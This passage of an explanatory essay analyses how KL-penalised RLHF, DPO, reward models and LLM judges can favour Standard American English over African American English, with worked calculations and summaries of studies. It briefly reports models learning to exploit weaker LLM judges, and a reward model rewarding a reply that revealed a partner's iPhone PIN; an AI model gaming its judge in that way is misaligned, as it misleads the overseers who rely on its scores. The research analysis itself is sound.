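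$$-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi)$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the entropy *H* rewards variety, while the other part rewards likelihood under the reference. A model trained with this penalty is therefore directly rewarded for writing text to which the reference assigns high probability.

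One can find the best possible model by guessing its form and checking that nothing beats it. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

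*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity. Training cannot change *Z*, and the divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best model.

For any two replies *s* and *a* to the same prompt, it follows that

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(s)}{\pi_0(a)}+\frac{r(s)-r(a)}{\beta}$$

If the two replies earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the best model keeps the reference's odds between them, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't help a reply that the reward model scores the same as its rival. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that when a problem has several correct answers with equal rewards and the penalty is weak, the optimal distribution tends to be concentrated.

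### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A large β weakens the evidence, so the update is small.

They prefer this account because it explains why the penalty is needed. If trainers maximised reward alone, the best model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A chatbot that can say only one thing is undesirable. Using the original model as the prior preserves its fluency and diversity.

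The reference model's probabilities, which serve as the prior, estimate which replies tend to follow a prompt in its training text, but the posterior determines how a chatbot answers a particular person. A low probability for African American English (AAE) may be a good estimate of what a random web page contains but a bad estimate of how someone who writes in AAE would like to be answered. Korbak and colleagues warn that the people who compare replies may favour particular language varieties, which would bias the evidence. Bias in the prior also affects the posterior, and recruiting better judges doesn't remove it.

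### Two replies with the same meaning

Suppose two 20-token replies have the same meaning, one in SAE and the other in AAE, and the reference model assigns the SAE reply a log-probability 0.56 nats per token higher, the average gap Yang measured. Over 20 tokens, the gap adds up to 11.2 nats, or odds of about 73,000 to 1 in favour of the SAE reply. With β at 0.1, the AAE reply needs 0.1 × 11.2 = 1.12 more reward to offset this gap.

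| Gap per token (nats) | Odds in favour of the SAE reply | Extra reward needed, β = 0.1 | Extra reward needed, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 73,000 to 1 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.28 | 270 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ziegler and colleagues used these two values of β for summaries, and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's outputs. If rewards are normally distributed, a reply that scores 1.12 above average on that scale scores higher than about 87 per cent of the others.

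The top row may not apply to a real chatbot. Yang measured the gap on prompts, using base models, while the reference model in RLHF has usually already learned from example answers. The gap could be wider if most of those answers are in standard English, or narrower if the user writes in AAE, since a good model should then assign AAE a higher probability. The models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* still tended to prefer SAE endings after AAE beginnings, so the context probably doesn't close the gap completely.

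Odds of 73,000 to 1 are also less unusual than they sound. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model write pairs of replies and found that the reference model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this. Two SAE replies can easily differ by 11 nats, but the difference can favour either reply, whereas the dialect gap nearly always favours SAE.

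The odds between two particular replies also differ from the odds between two dialects, because variable spelling divides probability among many versions of an AAE reply and makes each one look worse than AAE as a whole. If ten words in the reply each have two equally common spellings, there are 1,024 ways to write it, and together they are 6.9 nats more probable than any one of them. Counting all of them narrows the gap to 4.3 nats, or about 71 to 1.

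The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually scores a whole reply once, at the end, whereas the penalty adds up over the tokens. A longer reply therefore needs more reward to offset the penalty. A reply of 200 tokens with the same gap per token would need 11.2 more reward, which is out of reach on Ziegler's scale. Some newer algorithms, including the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), average over the tokens of each reply, so length should matter less with them.

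Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β until the model was 10 nats from the reference on continuations of 24 tokens. This was enough for judges to prefer its happier continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. At Yang's gap, replacing every continuation with an AAE counterpart would take about 13.4 nats, more than the 10 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

### Preference optimization and fluency penalties

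Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from a standard assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply *a* to reply *s* depends only on the difference in reward. Writing each reward in terms of $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, as in the derivation above, makes *Z* cancel:

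$$P(a\text{ preferred to }s)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts $\pi$ until these probabilities fit the choices that people made.

If the judges are evenly divided between the AAE reply and the SAE reply, the two terms must be equal, and the model fits the data perfectly by keeping the reference's odds of 73,000 to 1. With β at 0.1, the model would give both replies the same probability only if about 75 per cent of the judges preferred the AAE reply, since σ(1.12) is 0.75.

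DPO is working as intended here. It uses people's choices to decide how to change the reference, and an even split gives no reason to change it. But someone who knew only that the judges were evenly divided would hardly expect the chatbot to almost never write one of the replies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the reward implied by DPO is badly calibrated for replies that the reference gives a very low probability. It lists some methods that use no reference and others that average several.

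Searches for prompts can run into the same problem as Ziegler's unpenalised GPT-2. Someone who looks for a prompt that makes a model behave in a certain way, and scores candidates only on that behaviour, may get a string of nonsense. A common remedy is a fluency penalty, which means looking for the prompt *x* that maximises

$$S(x)+\lambda\log p(x)$$

where *S* is the score and *p* a language model. The winning prompt is also the most probable text under a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{S(x)/\lambda}$, which is the solution above with λ in place of β. There is no entropy term because the search wants one prompt rather than a range of them.

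With λ at 0.1, a 20-token prompt in AAE that *p* finds 11.2 nats less probable would again need a score 1.12 higher to compensate. A tester who used such a search to find prompts that make a chatbot misbehave could miss weaknesses that appear only in AAE. Averaging the log-probability over tokens would reduce the extra score needed to 0.056, whatever the prompt's length.

Trainers can use the same methods for models that write explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the KL-penalised objective and DPO. If readers find two explanations equally helpful, a model trained with either method will still be more likely to produce the one whose wording is more probable under the reference model.

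### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

The penalty is still normal in training on human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a typical part of RLHF. Practice varies more for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and are often rewarded for getting a checkable answer right.

*DAPO* (2025) leaves out the penalty, arguing that a model must be free to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Its reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so there is no reward model whose errors the model could exploit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that models can do better at mathematics with a weak penalty or none.

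Experiments with and without the penalty mostly fit this picture:

| Work | What the models learned | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) | Mathematics | Average accuracy of 53.4% with it and 54.0% without |
| *PrAg-PO* (2026) | Mathematics | A strong penalty (β = 0.04) delayed a collapse in training but lowered accuracy |
| *CARE-RFT* (2026) | Reasoning | Preserved calibration and factual accuracy but limited the gains in mathematics |
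| *APO* (2025) | Reasoning about images and text | Better results on general benchmarks, smaller gains in reasoning |

Some trainers also omit the penalty when the task is open-ended writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used no penalty by default, and its models learned to exploit the weaker of the language models that judged them. Adding a penalty did not stop this at any of the four strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. A penalty can prevent gibberish but still allow fluent text that merely pleases the judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) noted that an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training early would.

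These examples show that practice varies, but not what share of developers use the penalty. They measure accuracy, calibration and cheating, not the dialect or register of the replies. Yang trained no models, so that study can't isolate the penalty's effect either.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same AAE prompts with different values of β, using a reward that treats AAE and SAE versions of a reply equally. If training gets close to the objective's optimum, the share of replies in AAE should be the same for every β above zero. With no penalty (β = 0), the objective doesn't determine that share, so it could drift either way.

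Even without the penalty, the reference model would still influence what a chatbot learns to write, because training usually starts from that model. A chatbot learns only from the replies it tries. At odds of 73,000 to 1, it would write the SAE reply about 73,000 times for every AAE reply, so the AAE reply's higher reward would seldom affect training. With the penalty, according to *SAGE* (2026), improbable solutions to reasoning problems tend to stay suppressed even when they are correct and rewarded.

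### Protecting variety

The penalty can also preserve a minority form that training on the reward model alone could suppress. Suppose the reference model writes "going to" 70 per cent of the time and "gonna" 30 per cent, and a reward model scores one of them slightly higher, by 0.05.

| Strength of the penalty | Share of "gonna" if the reward favours "going to" | Share of "gonna" if the reward favours "gonna" |
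|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 29% | 31% |
| β = 0.1 | 21% | 41% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.3% | 98% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

When two forms compete, a strong likelihood penalty keeps both in use. As the penalty weakens, even a small preference can make the model use one form almost always. *Diverse Preference Learning* proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude in this way. Even if the reference model is neutral between two replies, a 60–40 split among judges gives the trained model odds of about 58 to 1 for the preferred reply when β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. Reward models have dialect preferences, which vary with the task, so speakers of a minority variety have some reason to want a strong penalty.

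Experiments and theory also support the view that the penalty can be protective. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the diversity of a model's output keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. This works only if the original model was reasonably capable, which for AAE would mean that it could already write AAE well.

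The penalty protects rare varieties much less than it protects "gonna". Suppose 1 per cent of the reference's replies are in AAE. If the new model stops writing AAE and keeps everything else in proportion, its divergence from the reference is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.001. A model that wrote only in AAE would have a divergence of 4.6 nats and a penalty of 0.46. The penalty is averaged over the replies that the new model writes, so replies it no longer writes don't count.

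*ARMOR* (2026) observed this imbalance in training. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly. That second divergence is averaged over the reference model's outputs and rises when the new model loses some of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues, however, that a model forgets less under reinforcement learning than under further training on example answers, because reinforcement learning can make a new behaviour more probable without disturbing old ones. Still, the protection is incomplete. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on preferences write less varied text than their base models.

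Since the penalty has two parts, trainers can give each its own weight. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes this. If variety has weight α and likelihood under the reference has weight γ, the best model becomes proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

When γ is half of α, the 11.2-nat gap between two equally rewarded replies shrinks to 5.6 nats, a probability ratio of 270 to 1. When γ is zero, the reference has no effect and the two replies become equally probable.

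Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the reference's influence in much this way, so that a model's replies would match people's preferences in the right proportions. The smaller of their two models, with 1.3 billion weights, then wrote nearly random text, and its replies had a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the perplexity was 7.15 with their method and 5.48 with the ordinary penalty, so a better model may depend less on the reference.

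To deal with the nonsense, the revised method drops the likelihood term only for text to which the reference gives at least a certain probability, which serves as a sign that the text is meaningful. This brought the two models 29 and 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did. But text below the cut-off still gets the ordinary penalty, and that could include correct AAE sentences to which the reference gives a low probability, as well as gibberish.

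## Reward models and language models used as judges

In the earlier example with a likelihood penalty, an AAE reply needed 1.12 more reward than an equivalent SAE reply to become equally probable. A reward model could supply some of that difference or add to the AAE reply's disadvantage by scoring it lower. The same question arises when developers use a chatbot to judge which of two texts is better.

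### Training a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single score for a prompt and reply. They then train the model on pairs of replies in which a person or another language model has chosen the better one. The usual loss for each pair comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

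$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

This formula doesn't include likelihood, but the original language model can still influence the scores. Suppose every reply in the training data is in SAE. A reward model can then fit the data perfectly whatever scores it gives to AAE replies, so those scores will depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Real preference data are close to this case. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier on datasets used to train reward models and found that AAE was underrepresented.

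A reward model could also come to favor probable text because of the human choices it is trained on. If people tend to prefer probable text, a reward model that learns their choices accurately will learn this tendency too.

### What the original model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their main word list came from psychologists, who had sorted the words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, with Cohen's *d* (the difference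 between two averages divided by a standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love".

The researchers then examined the language models' own probabilities for 82 of the nouns. Small Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference, both before and after instruction training.

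To see whether preference data would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 preferences also had a large gap. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its other tendencies.

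This is good evidence that a reward model can inherit a preference present in a base model's probabilities. But the experiments concern values, and comparing reward models with one another would miss a dialect bias that all base models share. Yang found that Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models all predict AAE less well than SAE. If reward models inherited a preference for SAE from all three, comparing them might reveal no difference.

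Grammar may also carry over less than values do. The prompts call for a noun, but the earlier scores showed similar patterns when the researchers included verbs and adjectives. The researchers therefore suggest that reward models are not very sensitive to grammar. One-word answers are a very limited test of this, since most distinctive features of AAE grammar need at least two words.

### People's preference for typical text

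Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who compare replies favour typical text. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They represent the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\varepsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the reply does the task, $\pi_0$ is a base model and ε is noise. A positive α means that people give extra credit for likelihood.

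To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the reply with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 under a Llama base model and 0.65 under the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in likelihood rose from one standard deviation below its average to one standard deviation above, a reply's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

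Multiplying α by a dialect gap gives a rough estimate of how this could affect AAE. With Yang's gap of 0.56 nats per token, an α of 0.57 would add 0.32 to the log-odds of choosing the SAE reply, so people would choose it over an equally good AAE reply about 58 per cent of the time. This is an extrapolation, since the HelpSteer pairs were not designed to differ in dialect.

Training with a likelihood penalty would then count likelihood twice, once in the penalty and once in the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that the best model becomes

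$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The 0.57 from the regression must be divided by the reply's length in tokens before it goes into this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 20 tokens, α is 0.57/20, or 0.0285. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.29, and the 11.2-nat gap between the two replies in the earlier example grows to 14.4 nats. The odds in favour of the SAE reply rise from 73,000 to 1 to about 1.8 million to 1. Without the correction, γ would be 6.7 and the gap 75 nats.

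The estimate of α may reflect more than a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and a good base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. Length could matter too, because later tokens in a long reply are often easier to predict and people may prefer longer replies. The regression on the matched pairs had no other predictor that could separate these effects. The relationship also can't be linear across the whole range of probabilities, since nobody would choose the highly probable, repetitive text that GPT-2 produces under beam search.

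Zhang and colleagues also used five smaller models to score 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. The preferred reply was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. These figures aren't adjusted for correctness, and the lowest are close to chance. Together, the results show a moderate association between likelihood and preference, but they can't show how much of it would remain if the two replies were equally good but in different dialects.

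### Language models as judges

GPT-4, rather than people, made the choices in one of the four datasets. Developers now often use language models as judges, both to compare chatbots and to produce training data. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether such judges favour particular languages and whether perplexity explains any preference.

One study used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each judge received a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, with an instruction to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most of the seven judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which suggests that they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse still favoured English almost every time,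 while M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

To test the role of perplexity, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, so that unfamiliar phrasing would not raise an answer's perplexity. They then compared the judge's preference between two answers with the difference in their log-perplexities. For M-Prometheus choosing between English and Chinese answers, the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge leaned further towards an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

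Zhou and colleagues also compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that added the answer's language. Adding the language improved the prediction most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. They conclude that a preference for low perplexity does not fully explain the bias.

That conclusion holds for perplexity as they measured it. They acknowledge that their rewriting method leaves some noise in the perplexities, which would weaken the correlation and cause more of the bias to be attributed to language. Perplexity per token is also a poor measure of how proficient a model is in a language, as the low perplexity of Yang's Khmer translations showed. A judge could likewise be much less proficient in Yoruba than its perplexity suggests, so part of the bias "beyond perplexity" may still come from unfamiliarity with the language.

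Comparing African American English (AAE) with Standard American English (SAE) would be cleaner than comparing English with Yoruba, because AAE and SAE versions of a text have similar numbers of tokens. But English and Yoruba differ far more than the two dialects do, so the size of the bias in this study can't be used to estimate its size for dialects.

### Seventeen reward models and translated replies

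Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on AAE. All had done well on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers removed the programming tasks and treated the remaining 1,843 examples as SAE. They translated the prompts and replies into AAE with ten grammar rules, then applied ten more rules that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had earlier judged each grammar rule to be at least 91 per cent accurate. Texts with the spelling changes had been rated 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

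All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE versions, giving the preferred reply the higher score less often. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In SAE, one model gave a refusal the higher score, but when the prompt left out "is" and the replies were in AAE, it gave the higher score to a reply that revealed the PIN.

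These results depend on the assumption that translation never changes which reply is better, which the researchers' own limited checks supported. But the researchers did not test SAE texts with a similar amount of unusual spelling, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss in accuracy is specific to AAE.

A second test compared the scores of the AAE and SAE versions of the same reply. Every model scored the SAE version higher on average, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03. If each effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are roughly normally distributed, the SAE version scored higher in about 67 to 85 per cent of pairs.

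The third test asked whether the prompt's dialect made a difference. After an AAE prompt, all 17 models still gave SAE replies higher scores than AAE replies, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. After an SAE prompt, the range was 0.39 to 0.96. The averages were 0.57 and 0.62, so writing the prompt in AAE reduced the advantage of SAE only slightly. A chatbot trained with these scores would have an incentive to answer in SAE whichever dialect the user wrote in. (Whether it ought to answer in the user's dialect is a separate question.)

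### Texts that people wrote

Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, and the pattern of lower scores for AAE largely disappeared. Six models gave SAE significantly higher scores, nine gave AAE significantly higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. Positive numbers in the table mean higher scores for SAE.

| Reward model | Effect size, replies translated by rules | Effect size, texts by people |
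|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Across the 17 models, effect sizes on the translated replies and on the human-written texts have a correlation of only about 0.2. RM-Mistral, for example, had the largest preference for SAE on the translated replies but almost none on the human-written texts, and Qwen had the smallest preference on the translated replies but the largest on the human-written texts. If both tests measured a model's general preference between SAE and AAE, their results would probably agree much more closely.

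The translated replies may have scored badly partly because they are strange. A program inserted dialect grammar and spellings into a chatbot's polished prose, and one of the resulting replies contains an invitation to "uploat" blood test results. A reward model that gave lower scores to misspelled answers would mark this reply down regardless of what it had learned about AAE. People's SAE rewrites probably also have tidier spelling than the originals, which should have helped SAE in the second collection, but more models favoured AAE there.

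The human-written test also has a weakness. Most of its texts are tweets, which are not replies to anything, so Mire and colleagues had to give the reward models an empty prompt. Developers don't train reward models to score text without a prompt, so the scores may depend on features that have little to do with quality. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the translated replies.

They also report that, in the human-written collection, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that a dialect classifier rated as more AAE-like. They see this as partly reconciling the two results. But this analysis compares texts on different subjects, so topic and tone can affect it. One model based on Mistral scored the AAE versions slightly higher within pairs, yet gave lower scores to more AAE-like texts overall. The pairs are better evidence about dialect because they hold the message fixed.

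Mire and colleagues have good evidence that reward models penalise chatbot replies translated into African American English (AAE) by rules, but they have not shown that reward models penalise the AAE that people write. Comparing reward model scores for replies AAE speakers wrote to ordinary prompts with scores for Standard American English versions of equal quality would separate the effect of dialect from that of artificial text.

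### The same answer to two versions of a question

Most of these tests changed the dialect of the reply, but Yang changed only the dialect of the question. Ten newer reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, scored the correct answer to each of the 1,200 reasoning problems after both versions of the question.

Eight of the ten had a significant average difference. Five scored the answer higher after the SAE question and three after the AAE question. The direction also varied by subject.

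| Type of problem | Average score after SAE minus score after AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the differences by subject were small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25. The averages also combine reward models with very different scales, so models with widely spread scores influence them most.

Yang's method can't directly confirm or refute the results for AAE replies. If an answer scores higher after an SAE question, the reward model rates it as a better response to that question, perhaps because the model interprets the question more reliably. The model wouldn't necessarily score an answer higher for being written in SAE.

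The results are evidence against the idea that reward models simply inherit their dialect preferences from likelihood. Yang tested two reward models from the research institute Ai2, both built on the same size of Llama. The one built on the base model favoured the SAE questions by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-trained version favoured the AAE questions by 0.19. The Llama base model had a higher loss on the AAE problems, and instruction-trained models also generally predicted them less well. Christian and colleagues may therefore be right that the starting model matters, even though its likelihoods don't determine which dialect scores higher.

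Yang also scored isolated words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, using Christian and colleagues' method. Some occurred only in the dialect versions of the paired texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the SAE versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect items scored higher on average under all ten reward models. The pooled effect size was 0.27, while the effect size was 0.24 for AAE alone and only 0.03 for Indian English.

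Reward models evidently don't give every dialect word a low score in every context. But "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, and the two groups of words differ in meaning as well as origin. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would score "wanna" in a helpful reply.

### Likelihood and reward on the same tweets

Of the 2,365 human-written pairs that Mire and colleagues used, 2,019 come from the tweets and rewrites on which Yang measured perplexity. Language models predicted the SAE version better in 92 per cent of Yang's pairs. Suppose a reward model had learned the preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues estimated, and otherwise treated the two versions as equal. It would score the SAE version higher whenever that version was more probable, which is in about 92 per cent of pairs.

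None of the 17 reward models comes close to this. Even Qwen, which favoured SAE most, has an effect size of 0.34, which means it would score the SAE version higher in about 63 per cent of pairs under the assumptions used above. Most of the others favoured AAE or neither version. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain how reward models score these texts, though it could still have a weaker influence alongside other preferences, such as one for a lively or informal tone.

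Some of the reward models are chatbots trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). They score a reply by taking the log-probability they give it and subtracting the log-probability the reference model gives it, so a reply doesn't score badly just because the reference model finds it improbable. The three models with "DPO" in their names all gave AAE higher scores on the human-written pairs, with effect sizes of 0.14, 0.44 and 0.49. But they gave the rule-translated AAE replies lower scores than the SAE originals, so the subtraction does not always prevent lower scores for dialect text.

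Yang and Mire and colleagues tested different models, and their averages could miss a link between likelihood and reward. A reward model could favour AAE on average because it rewards informal text, yet still lower the reward for each improbable form. To test for this link, one could score each pair with a reward model and the language model it was built on, then check whether pairs with a larger gap in likelihood also have a larger gap in reward.

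## Choosing a reference population openly

Perplexity filters, likelihood penalties and many AI-text detectors compare text with a reference population, but their users seldom say which one. Users could choose a population for a stated purpose and publish the choice. Some ways of doing this change only how they report a score, while others change the training data or the model.

### Scoring a text against others of its kind

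The cheapest way keeps the model and adds a comparison group. If the texts in a group *g* have an average loss of $\mu_g$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$, one can convert the loss of a text *x* into

$$z_g(x)=\frac{\text{NLL}(x)-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the text's loss exceeds the group's average. Al Ali and colleagues report both figures for several kinds of Czech text. The table applies them to an imaginary essay with a loss of 3.48 nats per token. The last column assumes that the losses in each group follow a normal distribution.

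| Comparison group | Average loss (nats) | Standard deviation | Essay's distance above the average | Texts in the group with a lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News websites | 2.82 | 0.36 | 1.8 standard deviations | 97% |
| General corpus | 3.30 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Native schoolchildren's essays | 3.19 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 72% |
| Learners' essays | 3.48 | 0.57 | 0 | 50% |

The essay would be very unusual among news articles, which a newspaper editor has reason to compare it with, but quite ordinary among other pupils' essays, which a teacher has reason to use. The comparison needs little data. If the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, a hundred essays give a group's average with a standard error of only 0.05 nats.

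But this correction removes only the average difference between groups. Suppose two equally good 20-token tweets are in African American English (AAE), one with three dialect forms and the other with one, and each form adds 4.6 nats to the model's total loss. The tweet with three forms then has a loss per token 0.46 nats higher. Both tweets are compared with the same group, so the corrected score still ranks the more standard one as more typical. A grader who relied on it would favour AAE writers who used fewer dialect forms.

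A model that has learned AAE well would not have this problem, though training one takes far more than a hundred texts. Trainers could also use such a model in a likelihood penalty. Suppose they combine two models as the reference, with a 90 per cent weight on one that predicts Standard American English (SAE) well and 10 per cent on one that predicts AAE equally well. If each version of a reply is equally probable under its own model and very improbable under the other, the SAE version is only 9 times as probable under the combined reference, compared with 73,000 times in the earlier example. With β at 0.1, the AAE reply would need 0.22 more reward to offset its larger penalty, down from 1.12. Variable spelling would raise that figure somewhat. Trainers would still have to choose the 10 per cent weight, but they could publish it and defend it.

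A page of spam is typical of spam, so comparing a text only with others of its kind can't show which kinds belong in a corpus. Someone still has to say what the score is for. The problem gets worse as the comparison group narrows, because almost everything a writer produces is normal when compared only with that writer's own work.

### Reporting how well a model fits each variety

A developer can also report the model's loss separately for each variety. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that does this for 546 kinds of English text and computer code, called domains. These include 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages and two sets of tweets, one associated with African American users and the other with white users.

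A single average can hide a large gap. Suppose 95 per cent of the test tokens are in SAE, with a loss of 2.90 nats, and 5 per cent are in AAE, with a loss of 3.46. The perplexity of the whole test set is 18.7. Closing the gap completely would lower this to 18.2, an improvement of less than 3 per cent that could easily go unnoticed. The average of the two varieties' perplexities, counted equally, would fall from 25.0 to 18.2. *Paloma* reports averages of this kind, along with the perplexity for each domain.

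A larger model can do better in every domain and still predict some words worse. Magnusson and colleagues compared two Pythia models and found that the one with 7 billion weights had lower perplexity in every domain than the one with 1 billion. Yet the smaller model better predicted 8.5 per cent of vocabulary items in a collection of popular websites and 32.1 per cent in the tweets, the highest share of any source. Its advantage on such items also appeared slightly more often in the African American tweets than in the white-aligned ones (77.6 per cent of cases against 71.3). Overall perplexity is a poor guide to how well a model predicts such words, because about 5 per cent of the vocabulary accounts for roughly half of the total loss. Perplexity could therefore fall because a model predicts "the" and "of" much better, even if it predicts "finna" worse.

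A high perplexity in one domain still needs interpretation. One of the six models the researchers trained had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of academic papers and 14 on another. The first collection contained a lot of typesetting code, so the difference came mainly from how people had prepared the files. The two sets of tweets aren't translations of each other, so a gap between them can reflect topic as well as dialect. Magnusson and colleagues therefore recommend using perplexity to find out what a model is learning, but advise against using it to decide what the model should learn.

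The method requires computing time and the removal of some training data. To keep test text out of training, the researchers removed every training document that shared a sufficiently long paragraph with the benchmark, which took out at most 2.8 per cent of any corpus. This tends to remove long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. A released model ought to be trained on that speech, so the researchers urge caution about using the procedure for products.

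### Who draws the borders

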